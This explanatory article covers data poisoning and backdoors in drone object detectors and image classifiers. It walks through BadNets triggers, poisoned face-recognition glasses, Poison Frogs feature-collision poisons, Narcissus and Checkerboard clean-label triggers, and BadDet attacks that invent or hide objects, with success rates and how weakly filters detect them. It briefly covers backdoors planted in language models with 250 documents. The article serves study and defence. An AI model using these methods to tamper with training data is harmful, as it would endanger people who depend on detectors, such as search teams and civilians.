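# Training-data tampering in drone vision systems, and how organisations can recognise AI-specific risks

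## How a drone learns to recognise objects, and what altering its training images can do

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what the trained model does. In a camera drone, the model at risk is usually an object detector, a vision model that draws a box around each object in an image and names its class, such as truck, ambulance or person. A detector learns to do this from thousands of labelled images, so anyone who can change some of the images or labels can change what the drone later recognises. The damage may be obvious in the first test, or it may stay hidden until a particular vehicle or visual cue appears in view. Reading the drone's program code would not reveal a hidden fault of this kind, because the fault is in the numbers the model learned during training.

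Suppose a company wants a drone that can tell ambulances and trucks apart. It has 10,000 aerial photographs for training, 5,000 of each, and somebody has altered 100 of them. The poisoning rate, the share of training images that someone has altered, is 1%. The size of this collection is realistic. *Vision Meets Drones* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2018) presented a public benchmark that includes 10,209 still images from 14 Chinese cities, with objects marked by box and category.

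### From the camera to a decision

For each frame from the drone's camera, the detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. An image classifier is simpler and gives one class to a whole image. The earliest backdoor experiments used classifiers, so it is worth checking which kind of model a given result concerns. The YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of detectors is common in this field. *A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (Pandey, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found YOLO in more than 39.5% of 173 studies of vision for autonomous drones.

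When the target blurs or a tree briefly hides it, the detector's box disappears. A tracker therefore links boxes from frame to frame, so that the ambulance in one frame is treated as the same ambulance in the next. Traffic studies with drones and fixed cameras typically pair a detector with a lightweight tracker, according to the review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026).

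*Project SCOUT* (Yousuf, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an interceptor drone, built at Drexel University, that keeps itself between an incoming drone and a boundary it protects. All the computing, from detection to flight control, runs on board without a ground station. The YOLO detector and the steps that follow process 48 frames a second. The tracker first matches detection boxes with a confidence of at least 0.50 to the targets it already follows, then tries weaker boxes, down to 0.06, in case the target is blurred. A filter discards any box that has jumped by more than twice the diagonal of the previous box, unless its confidence exceeds the highest of the last ten frames. The controller then converts the target's distance from the centre of the image into sideways and vertical speed. In flight, the system held valid detections of the target in 92.2% of frames.

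These filters handle a detector's occasional errors well but would do very little about consistent ones. An ambulance labelled "truck" with high confidence in every frame still moves smoothly across the picture and passes each check, so a tracker is no real protection against poisoning.

In the last step, a person or a program decides how to act on what the drone has detected. In one outdoor trial in *AeroDaaS* (2026), a drone set out to search four waypoints for a person in a hazard vest. Its detector found the vest at the second waypoint. This detection triggered a change of mission, and the drone stopped searching and followed the person for six minutes, to a safe point 40 metres from where it had started.

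### What a label is, and what training does with it

The label for one of the fictional company's photographs might consist of the word "ambulance" and the numbers 0.42, 0.61, 0.05 and 0.04. The word is the class, and the numbers describe the bounding box, which is the rectangle around the vehicle. The first two numbers give the position of the box's centre across and down the picture, and the last two give its width and height, all as fractions of the picture's size. In a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, this ambulance takes up about 64 pixels by 29, which leaves the model little detail to learn from.

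Training begins with a model whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, give poor guesses. A training program runs photographs through the model, compares the results with the labels, computes an error called the loss, and nudges the parameters in the direction that makes the loss smaller. It goes through the whole collection many times. In symbols, it looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

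$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the model's answer, $\ell$ the loss on that one photograph, and $N$ is 10,000.

This formula compares the model's answer with the label, not with what was really on the ground. If a photograph of an ambulance is labelled "truck", answering "truck" lowers the loss. Training adjusts the parameters to fit the 100 altered photographs in the same way as the other 9,900.

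A careful reviewer might find the altered photographs, but the work is larger than the number of photographs suggests. The full benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, including video frames, has more than 2.5 million labelled objects in 179,264 images, or about 14 per image. *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge* (2020), a later paper on the same dataset, discusses the difficulty of collecting such data with fully manual annotation. If the company's photographs were as crowded as the benchmark's, and each altered one had a single wrong box, the reviewer would be looking for 100 boxes among 140,000.

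Training sets also tend to combine images from several sources. Yousuf and colleagues trained their detector on 184,400 images from four existing datasets. They then fine-tuned it, which means they continued the training on a narrower collection, in this case 3,931 images they had gathered and labelled of the drone they wanted to intercept. Their own images made up about 2% of the total. Many organisations go further and start from a pretrained model, which somebody else has already trained, so they may never see most of the training images.

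### Scoring a detector

The company keeps some photographs out of training and tests the finished model on them. *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) explains that plain accuracy is uninformative here because nobody labels the empty parts of a picture, so correct "nothing here" answers can't be sensibly counted. Testers instead check whether each predicted box matches a labelled one. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together. A common rule, which *Multi-visual modality micro drone-based structural damage detection* (2025) applies to drone images, is to accept the predicted box if the result is at least 0.5.

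These matches are used to calculate two summary scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's boxes that are right) and recall (the share of real objects it detects). Mean average precision, or mAP, is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over all classes.

Suppose the company's test photographs contain 500 ambulances. The detector marks 480 objects as ambulances and is right about 450 of them. Its precision is 450/480, or 0.94, its recall is 450/500, or 0.90, and its F1 score is 0.918. These scores measure the model's clean performance, which is how well it does on ordinary images without an attacker's cue.

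### Three things the 100 photographs could do

*General loss of accuracy.* Suppose the 100 altered images are photographs of ordinary ambulances relabelled "truck". This is dirty-label poisoning, in which the altered images carry wrong labels. The other 4,900 ambulance photographs are still labelled correctly, so the model can best keep its average loss low by continuing to answer "ambulance". It may memorise a few of the mislabelled photographs, but otherwise little changes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that wrong labels may have to make up a large percentage of the data before they degrade a model's overall performance, and that such degradation usually shows in precision, recall and F1. The attack therefore suits a saboteur poorly, because it may need many wrong labels and testing should catch it before the drone flies, provided that nobody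 has altered the test photographs too.

*Failure on one chosen object.* Suppose instead that all 100 photographs show one particular ambulance, an old one with an unusually long body, from many angles and always with the label "truck". No correctly labelled training photograph shows this vehicle, so the model can fit all 100 with little effect on its other answers. If the vehicle appears once in the test set, and the model now labels it a truck when it would otherwise have found it, the count of correct ambulances drops from 450 to 449 and F1 from 0.918 to 0.917. No one would investigate so small a drop, which helps explain why NIST calls this kind of attack, targeted poisoning, "notoriously challenging to defend against".

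A backdoor is hidden behaviour, learned in training, that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. Suppose the 100 photographs show a variety of ambulances, each with an orange square on its roof and the label "truck". Orange squares appear nowhere else in the collection, so the model can lower its loss on these 100 by associating the square with "truck", without having to change its answers on the other 9,900. The first backdoor experiments, BadNets in 2017, also relied on a small patch and a changed label.

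Targeted poisoning, as with the long-bodied ambulance, fixes the target during training. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose the target later by putting an orange square on any ambulance, and the drone still identifies every other ambulance correctly. The company's test contains no orange squares, so F1 stays at exactly 0.918.

To measure a backdoor, researchers add the trigger to test images and count how often the model does what the attacker wanted. This share is called the attack success rate. If 460 of the 500 test ambulances are classified as trucks once they have the square, the rate is 92%. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure to other kinds of misbehaviour in detectors, such as no longer detecting an object. However, the company's detector misses 50 of the 500 ambulances even without the trigger, so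 an attack meant to make ambulances disappear would seem to succeed 10% of the time even if it did nothing. Only someone who knows the trigger, such as the researcher who planted it, can compute the rate, so a company that merely suspects a backdoor cannot use this measure.

In all these cases the labels were wrong, and a patient reviewer might notice a truck with a red cross on it. Clean-label poisoning removes that chance because the labels still look correct. The attacker could put the orange square on 100 trucks and leave the label "truck" in place. The labels are then accurate, but the model may still come to associate the square with trucks. The association is weaker because the model could already recognise most of those trucks by their shape. That fits with NIST's remark that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples, although they rest on the more realistic assumption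 that the attacker can get images into the collection but cannot control how people label them.

### Poisoning and evasion

Poisoning is easy to confuse with evasion, which fools an already trained model by changing its input images, without altering its training. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) gives the standard example of a panda photograph that a model classified as a gibbon after changes too faint for a person to notice. The equivalent for the drone would be a pattern on an ambulance roof, designed to exploit an existing weakness in a detector trained on untampered images.

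An orange square on a roof and an evasion pattern on a roof may look much alike to a bystander. But an evasion attacker has to find a weakness in the finished model, while a backdoor attacker has already put one there and can pick a cue that suits the occasion. The backdoor attacker has to act twice, however. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the data the model meets in use. The company could expose a backdoor by checking the training photographs, but those checks would not help against evasion, which doesn't involve tampering with them.

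The need to reach the training data also makes poisoning hard in practice, as NIST says. The real cases it lists involve a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service, and none involves a camera system. All three kept learning from material that outsiders could send in.

### Fewer people between the detector and the outcome

The effect of a wrong identification depends on what happens next. In June 2026 two hikers went missing in Australia's Snowy Mountains, and Fire and Rescue NSW (2026) reported that its crew found them with an AI-equipped drone. According to the trade site DroneXL (2026), the software flagged a shape that had a modest probability of being a person, and a pilot flew over and decided whether it was. DroneXL advises setting the threshold low and letting the pilot rule out false alarms, which seems right for accidental errors. If the software marks a rock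 as a hiker, the search loses only a few minutes, but if it misses a hiker, the pilot has nothing to check unless somebody is also watching the raw video. Even an attentive pilot relying on its alerts would therefore not catch poisoning that makes the software miss people in a certain colour of jacket.

Without a pilot, errors in the other direction also go uncorrected. On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, but that it selected its exact target, most likely propane tanks, after it arrived. In earlier models, a remote pilot selected the target and AI handled only the final approach. The account relies on Ukrainian officers, forensic investigators and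 drone experts, who cite the lack of antennas and the onboard Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, the product family that the Drexel interceptor also uses. Nvidia confirmed the make of the modules from photographs, though Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the published article does not show the remains of the drone from the July 6 attack.

Nobody was in a position to overrule that drone's detector if it mistook something else for a propane tank. The drone hit a wall before it reached the tanks, and nobody has suggested that poisoning played any part in those deaths. Jamming gives designers a reason to build drones this way, since a drone that decides on board does not need a radio link. Russia increasingly uses drones with automatic target detection against Kyiv to get around Ukrainian jamming, according to *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary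 of a *Financial Times* report. In it, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, says the standard program keeps a jammed drone searching for a target for as long as it has fuel.

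## Poisoned image classifiers: the BadNets stop sign and images with correct labels

The orange square on the ambulance roof has a real precedent in the yellow square on a stop sign in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The paper considered a customer who pays somebody else to train a model, or downloads a finished one, and then checks it on a private test set. The attacker controls the whole training process, not just some of the images, and so has more power than an outsider would have against a drone company that trains its own detector. Still, the attack relied mainly on altered training data, and later researchers kept that method while removing most of the attacker's other advantages.

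### The stop sign

Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits. Their trigger was one bright pixel in a corner that is dark in every normal image, and they tried all 90 ways of making the classifier mistake one digit for another. The error rate on ordinary digits never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. They noted that the attack worked even when altered images made up only 10% of the training set, a large share by the standards of later work.

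They then used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs, with boxes and labels for stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The model, Faster R-CNN, is an object detector, so it draws boxes as well as assigning classes, but the attack targeted only the class. Attacks on the boxes came later. In copies of some training images, the team pasted a trigger about the size of a Post-it note onto the stop sign and changed the label to "speed limit". They trained one model with a yellow square as the trigger, one with a picture of a bomb and one with a picture of a flower.

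| | No backdoor | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs with the trigger classified as speed limits | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Average accuracy on ordinary signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |

All three triggers worked, and average accuracy on ordinary signs fell by at most three points. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 12 points. A customer who compared each class with the results of an honestly trained model might have questioned this drop. But the customer in this scenario usually has no such model, only a minimum score that the finished product has to reach.

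A sticker also covers part of the sign, so it could cause errors even in a clean model, one without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues checked this with signs of all three classes. The yellow square lowered the clean model's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, whereas a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the square appeared scored 1.3%. Most of the effect therefore came from the backdoor. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the backdoored model classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. This shows that a paper square can trigger a backdoor trained on squares pasted into images, though one photograph is weak evidence about physical attacks in general.

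### Why a clean test misses the backdoor

A very small model is enough to show how one set of numbers can handle both the true task and the backdoor. Suppose the fictional company's model computes a single score for each vehicle,

$$s = 2T - 2A + wQ$$

where $T$ is 1 if the vehicle has the shape of a truck, $A$ is 1 if it has the shape of an ambulance, $Q$ is 1 if there is an orange square on the roof, and each is 0 otherwise. The model answers "truck" if $s$ is positive and "ambulance" if it is negative. The weight $w$ is the only number that training can still change.

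With $w = 5$, an ordinary truck scores 2 and an ordinary ambulance scores −2, so the model classifies both correctly. An ambulance with a square scores −2 + 5 = 3, so the model classifies it as a truck. The backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary images because it has a separate term in the score.

Training pushes $w$ towards this value. A common loss for such a model is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the score in favour of the labelled class. If $w$ is 0, the loss is 0.127 on each of the 9,900 untouched photographs and 2.127 on each of the 100 altered ones, for an average of 0.147. If $w$ is 5, the loss on each altered photograph falls to 0.049 and the average to 0.126. The loss on the untouched photographs does not change, so nothing pulls $w$ back towards zero.

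In the company's test set, $Q$ is 0 in every photograph, so the last term is 0 whatever $w$ is, and models with $w = 5$ and $w = 0$ get the same F1 score. Testing on ten times as many photographs would not distinguish the two models unless some of the photographs contained the square.

Something similar seems to happen inside a real network, although it has no separate term for the trigger. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. They were in the last of the sign model's convolutional layers, which turn an image into features. The two jobs share the rest of the network, so side effects such as the loss on speed-limit signs are possible, but a tester can't count on them. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) trained 180 poisoned models with three architectures,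 four triggers and two datasets. The success rate varied widely and exceeded 60% for several combinations, but the choice of trigger had very little effect on accuracy.

### What survived the Swedish retraining

In the last BadNets experiment, the customer downloads the American model and adapts it to Swedish signs, which come in five classes. She keeps the convolutional layers and trains new final layers on clean Swedish images. The new layers have new classes, which removes the old association between the sticker and "speed limit", but the neurons that respond to the sticker can remain in the layers she kept. Because no Swedish training image contains a sticker, the new layers are never trained with those neurons active.

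The adapted model's accuracy was 61.6% on Swedish signs with the sticker and 74.9% on ordinary ones. A Swedish model built from an untampered American one scored 70.2% with the sticker and 72.7% without it, so the backdoor lowered accuracy on signs with the sticker by about nine points. The 25% drop given in the paper's abstract requires a further step, in which the attacker multiplies the weights leading into the trigger neurons before publishing the model. With a factor of 20, accuracy on signs with the sticker fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the untampered model, and accuracy on ordinary signs fell to 68.3%. An attacker who can only tamper with images could not take this step.

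So the backdoor survived in a weaker and less specific form. How much survives depends heavily on the retraining. Truong and colleagues found that a few more rounds of training on clean images removed most of the effect in their models. A backdoor is most likely to survive when an organisation freezes most of a downloaded model and trains only its last layers, as the BadNets customer did.

### A pair of glasses

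Later in 2017, researchers at Berkeley studied an attacker who has no control over training. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the attacker knows neither the model nor the training set and can only add a few labelled pictures, as a dishonest member of a data collection team could. The attacker wants a face recognition system to identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as one particular person.

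The training data had about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Chen and colleagues added 57 pictures of other people with purple sunglasses edited onto their faces, labelled with the name of the person they wanted to impersonate. The trained model then mistook around 90% of test faces with the same sunglasses for that person. Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained on clean data, and other glasses never activated the backdoor. When the attacker only wanted one specific face photograph to pass for somebody else, five added pictures were enough in all ten trials.

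To hide the glasses from reviewers, Chen and colleagues also tried blending them into the training pictures at 20% opacity and using the full-strength version only after training. With 57 such pictures, the purple sunglasses still worked more than 90% of the time, but large black-framed reading glasses worked only 7.25% of the time. They suggest that the sunglasses work better because they cover more of the face.

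For a test with real glasses, five friends put on a pair of sunglasses and a pair of reading glasses and posed from five angles. Edited pictures alone were not enough, so the attacker also had to add 20 real photographs of the other four people in the same glasses. With the sunglasses, the attack reached 100% success for two of the five friends after 40 added pictures in total, but stayed below 100% for the others even after 200. Abbasi and colleagues similarly conclude from later studies that physical triggers often work well but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. Drone images are difficult in all three respects. The ambulance in the earlier example was 64 pixels long, so a roof sticker a tenth of its length would measure about six pixels by six.

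The labels in this attack are still wrong, so a reviewer who knows the impersonated employee's face would see 57 strangers under that employee's name.

### Why correct labels make the attacker's work harder

In the small model above, the simplest clean-label attack, which puts an orange square on correctly labelled trucks, is weak because increasing $w$ barely reduces the loss on those photographs. Raising $w$ from 0 to 5 lowers the loss on a truck with a square from 0.127 to about 0.001, a reduction of 0.126. The same change lowers the loss on a mislabelled ambulance with a square by 2.078, more than sixteen times as much.

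Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, measured this difference on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny training pictures in ten classes. With 25 altered pictures, the BadNets patch succeeded 88.12% of the time when the labels were wrong and 2.60% of the time when they were correct. Attackers who want correct labels therefore need a more effective method than adding this patch to correctly labelled pictures.

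### Poison Frogs

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that uses no trigger. The attacker picks one image, called the target, that the trained model will be given in use, and wants the model to misclassify it. The attacker cannot change the target, and an honest expert, not the attacker, labels all the training images.

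The method relies on the way a network represents an image. The last layer but one turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the final layer assigns a class on the basis of that list alone. Two pictures that look nothing alike to a person can have almost the same features. The attacker searches for a picture $p$ that solves

$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \lVert f(x) - f(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - b\rVert^2$$

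Here $t$ is the target and $b$, the base, is an ordinary picture from the class the attacker wants the model to assign to the target. If the target is the company's old long-bodied ambulance and the attacker wants the model to answer "truck", $b$ is a photograph of a truck. Any candidate picture is $x$, and its features are $f(x)$.

The first term is the squared distance between the candidate's features and the target's, which is small when the network represents the candidate almost as it represents the ambulance. The second term is the squared distance between the candidate and the truck photograph, pixel by pixel, which is small when a person would still see that truck. The number $\beta$ sets how much weight the second term gets relative to the first. Suppose the untouched truck photograph has a feature distance of 100 and a pixel distance of 0, while an altered version has a feature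 distance of 2 and a pixel distance of 60. With $\beta = 0.5$ the totals are 100 and 32, so the altered version is the better candidate. With $\beta = 2$ they are 100 and 122, so the search favours images closer to the original truck.

The reviewer sees a truck and correctly labels it "truck". Training then adjusts the final layer's boundary to put this picture on the truck side, although its features lie among those of the ambulances. This adjustment will probably also put the target image, its nearest neighbour, on the truck side.

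In the first experiment, the victim took InceptionV3, a large public model, and retrained only the final layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each. The attacker added a single altered picture. Shafahi and colleagues repeated this for 1,099 targets and succeeded every time, while overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2%. They acknowledge that the setting helped, because the final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 training pictures and so could fit every picture, however odd.

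One altered picture was not enough when the victim retrained all the layers. The attack relies on a flaw in the early layers that gives the altered frog the features of an aeroplane, and retraining corrects that flaw. The altered frog's features then become like those of other frogs again, while the target aeroplane's features stay the same. To overcome this, the researchers used 50 altered pictures and blended a copy of the target into each at up to 30% opacity. About 60% of attempts to make a bird pass for a dog then succeeded. Attempts to make an aeroplane pass for a frog succeeded 53% of the time with randomly chosen aeroplanes and 70% of the time with those the model had been least sure about.

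The attacker in all these experiments knows the victim's model and its parameters, but not its training data. Shafahi and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that many organisations start from the same few public models. That is a fair argument for anyone who adapts a well-known pretrained network, but it is less convincing for a company that retrains the whole model and keeps the result private.

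### The objection from laboratory conditions

Two years later, Tom Goldstein, who had co-written Poison Frogs, also co-wrote the best-known critique of this research, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2020). The paper reproduced several published attacks under their original conditions and then changed one condition at a time. The Poison Frogs method had a 92% success rate under its original conditions. The rate fell to 51% when the victim used the most common training procedure of the time, which randomly cropped and flipped the training pictures. It was below 20% when the victim used a different network from the one for which the attacker had prepared the pictures, and 7% when the target picture was mirrored from left to right.

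The last of these results should matter most for drones. A poisoned detector is useful to an attacker only if it fails on the vehicle itself, and a drone will never photograph the vehicle twice from exactly the same position in the same light. Schwarzschild and colleagues make the same point about attacks without a trigger. Researchers had presented these attacks as a way to hide a certain model of car, but had generally built them around a single image.

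They also looked at the altered pictures and found that some would not pass as clean, including a supposedly harmless cat that was unrecognisable. Their own benchmark therefore limits the change in each pixel to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. In that benchmark, when the victim retrained only the final layer, the Poison Frogs method succeeded on CIFAR-10 22% of the time if the attacker knew the model and 7% of the time if not. Against networks trained from scratch, it succeeded 1.33% of the time.

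Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many of the methods are no practical threat but that some recent ones should concern practitioners. In their benchmark, a newer method, Bullseye Polytope, succeeded in 85% of attempts on CIFAR-10 and 100% on a harder dataset when the attacker knew the model, but in only about 10% when the attacker did not. Another, Witches' Brew, succeeded in 26% and 32% of attempts against networks trained from scratch.

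### How later attacks answered it

Much of the following work reads like a reply to the critique, though some of it came earlier. Zhu (2019) had already noted in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that clean-label attacks worked only against models the attacker fully knew, and set out to poison unknown ones. That method was among those that did badly in the benchmark, with a 7% success rate against unknown models. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports the first successful clean-label attack on networks that the victim trains from scratch.

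The strongest reply, Narcissus, brings back the trigger. The attacker computes a faint pattern that makes a model more confident that a picture of a bird shows a bird, and adds it to a few correctly labelled bird pictures. Later, they add a stronger version to any image they want the model to classify as a bird. Unlike an arbitrary patch, the pattern reinforces the features of a bird instead of competing with them. The attacker needs some pictures of birds and some public pictures of other things, but no access to the rest of the training set.

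Zeng and colleagues altered 25 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, a poisoning rate of 0.05%, and the model then classified 97.36% of test pictures containing the trigger as birds. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 95.20%, compared with 95.59% without poisoning. In a collection of 12,454 face photographs, altering three pictures gave the attack a success rate of 99.89%. The victim models' training included random cropping and flipping, which had badly weakened the older attacks. The team suggests that face datasets are easy to attack partly because faces look so alike. Overhead photographs of vehicles are rather uniform too, which would help an attacker if this explanation is right.

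The test conditions still favoured the attacker in some ways. In the main tests, the attacker prepared the pattern on the same type of network that the victim used, although the attack also worked when the networks differed. The pattern was three times as strong in the test pictures as in the training pictures, which is easy to do in an image file but much harder on a real roof. However, Zeng and colleagues also demonstrated a version on physical objects without this amplification.

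The attack in *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) needed even less. It used a fixed pattern derived mathematically, without training a model or looking at any data. The researchers altered 20 CIFAR-10 pictures and reached 95.72%. None of the 19 defences they tried consistently removed the backdoor without a substantial loss of performance. The critics were right that the attacks of 2018 required the attacker to know too much, but that is no longer a good reason to ignore clean-label backdoors in image classifiers.

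Other parts of the objection have held up better. *HalluProbe* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, still describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker than those with wrong labels, though harder to notice. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports that existing clean-label attacks lost much of their effect when applied to AI-generated training pictures. It is therefore still unsafe to assume that results from one kind of training data apply to another.

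### What a poisoning rate leaves out

Schwarzschild and colleagues also criticised the poisoning rate as a measure. When they held it at 1% and varied the size of the training set, attack success rose or fell with no consistent pattern. The poisoning rate alone is therefore not enough to compare two experiments.

The altered pictures in these attacks all carry the same label, so they can make up a far larger share of that class than of the whole dataset. The table gives both shares, assuming that each dataset's classes are equal in size.

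| Experiment | Altered images | Share of training set | Share of the chosen class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, sunglasses | 57 | 0.01% | about 11% | around 90% |
| Zeng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 97.36% |
| Zeng and colleagues, Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | 0.05% | 10% | 85.81% |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 95.72% |
| Yang and colleagues, IN-100 | 520 | 0.4% | about 40% | over 83% |

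When a dataset has many classes, an attacker who poisons a tiny share of the whole can still have altered a tenth of the training images in one class, or even close to half. This is possible if a single supplier provides most of the pictures of some rare vehicle. It differs from hiding 25 pictures among 5,000 pictures of birds, but the overall poisoning rate, which is the figure usually reported, does not distinguish between the two.

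For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 altered documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although this was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents the attack failed. The number 250 can't be assumed to hold for photographs, but the finding gives reason to doubt that a larger training set dilutes the poison.

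### Which objects are easy targets, and which altered images filters find

An average success rate can also hide wide variation between attacks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran the method behind Witches' Brew against 100 CIFAR-10 aeroplane images, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the other nine classes. They repeated each of the 900 attacks eight times, with 1% of the training images altered. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked all eight times, while 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time. The average is far above the 26% in the benchmark, at least partly because the benchmark also averaged over types of network that the attacker had not been given.

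Xu and colleagues could predict this difference from how often clean models classified a picture correctly during training. They trained the models from 100 random starting points. Attacks succeeded 93.83% of the time on pictures that the models classified inconsistently. On pictures classified correctly almost throughout, the rate was as low as 47.28% for some of the attacker's possible target classes. Shafahi and colleagues had also found that their least typical aeroplanes were easier to attack. An organisation can calculate this without attacking anything, and the drone company would probably find that its long-bodied ambulance is the most vulnerable, because it looks so unlike the others.

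Finding the altered images is harder. *RPP* (2026) compares filters that search a training set for poisoned samples. Five older filters found between 86% and 98% of BadNets images but only between 2% and 22% of Narcissus images. One of the five flagged 9.3% of the Narcissus images and 26.7% of the clean ones, so an image it flagged was less likely to be poisoned than one it let through. A sixth filter, SCALE-UP, found 67.3% of the Narcissus images but also flagged 19.5% of the clean ones. Its detection rate fell to 10.1% when the classes were very unequal in size. At SCALE-UP's better rates, the company with 100 altered photographs among 10,000 would have to sort about 67 poisoned photographs from 1,930 clean ones by eye. Its reviewers couldn't find the poisoned ones by looking for wrong labels, because every label would be correct.

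## Poisoned object detectors: BadDet, BadDet+ and DETOUR

The BadNets attack changed only the labels on a detector's bounding boxes, but an attacker may gain more by removing or adding a box. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) presents four attacks on detectors and explains why detectors are harder to attack than classifiers.

A backdoor in a classifier only has to link the trigger to one answer per image. A detector locates and names several objects, so a poisoned one also has to learn which of them the trigger affects. Detectors also score many candidate boxes, several of which usually overlap the same vehicle. To hide an ambulance, an attacker has to make the model reject all of these boxes, because the drone will still find the ambulance if even one remains.

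### Four things a poisoned detector can do

In BadDet, the attacker releases a poisoned dataset and has no access to the training. Different edits to the label files produce different failures.

To make the detector report an object that isn't there, the attacker pastes the trigger into a training image and adds a box around it labelled "person". A search drone trained on such images may report a hiker wherever someone has left the same marker on the ground, and a pilot then has to check. To make the detector mislabel one object, the attacker puts the trigger on it, keeps the box and changes the label, as with the orange square that causes an ambulance to be labelled a truck.

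A single trigger can also make the detector mislabel every object in the picture. A drone surveying a car park might count all the cars and ambulances as trucks because one marked tarpaulin is in view. Finally, the attacker can make an object disappear by deleting its box from the training labels, so that training treats that part of the picture as background. The drone might later fly over a hiker wearing a certain badge and draw no box around her.

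Chan and colleagues tested these attacks on YOLOv3 and on Faster R-CNN, the detector from the BadNets experiment. They used public collections of everyday photographs and added every trigger digitally. (A Dutch test later repeated BadDet on military vehicles.) The table shows the attacks' success rates on COCO, which has 80 object classes. The last two columns show the success rates after the poisoned models were retrained on clean images from a smaller collection, PASCAL VOC.

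| Outcome | Share of training images altered | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN, retrained | YOLOv3, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented object | 10% | 95.4% | 95.8% | 93.8% | 92.1% |
| One object misnamed | 30% | 62.8% | 59.4% | 18.1% | 17.6% |
| Every object misnamed | 30% | 47.4% | 48.5% | 13.9% | 14.5% |
| Disappearing object | 20% | 80.0% | 57.4% | 63.0% | 50.9% |

Attacks that make a detector report a nonexistent object work best because the model only has to recognise the trigger, whatever else is in the picture. Making a person disappear is harder because the trigger has to cancel the features of a real person. The same trigger hid fewer than 5% of people from detectors that had not been poisoned, so the attack did more than cover people up.

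A disappearance attack also needs many examples of the object it hides. When Chan and colleagues tried to hide sheep instead of people, they could alter only 1% of the training images, and the success rate on VOC fell from 67.3% to 37.2%. A rare vehicle gives the attacker few boxes to delete, whereas a rare class helped the attacker against classifiers because a few altered pictures made up a large share of it.

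Retraining on clean images removed most of the misclassification, apparently because the two datasets define some classes differently. The "tv" class in VOC, for example, includes computer monitors and laptops. After retraining, the trigger caused the detector to label only 5% of the objects in this class as people, compared with 38% of cars. A company that adapts a downloaded detector therefore has more reason to worry about invented and missing objects than about wrong labels.

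The detector attacks alter a far larger share of the images than the classifier attacks do. At 30%, the fictional company would have 3,000 altered photographs among its 10,000, and in BadDet's version of misnaming, every car and dog in an altered photograph would be labelled "person". A reviewer who opened ten photographs at random would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one altered photograph.

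### An ambulance with two labels

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, repeated the attack that misnames one object and found a flaw in how researchers had scored it. The usual attack success rate counts an ambulance with the trigger as a success if the detector draws a "truck" box on it, even if it also draws an "ambulance" box in the same place. Dunnett and colleagues therefore added the true detection rate, the share of triggered objects whose real class the detector still finds.

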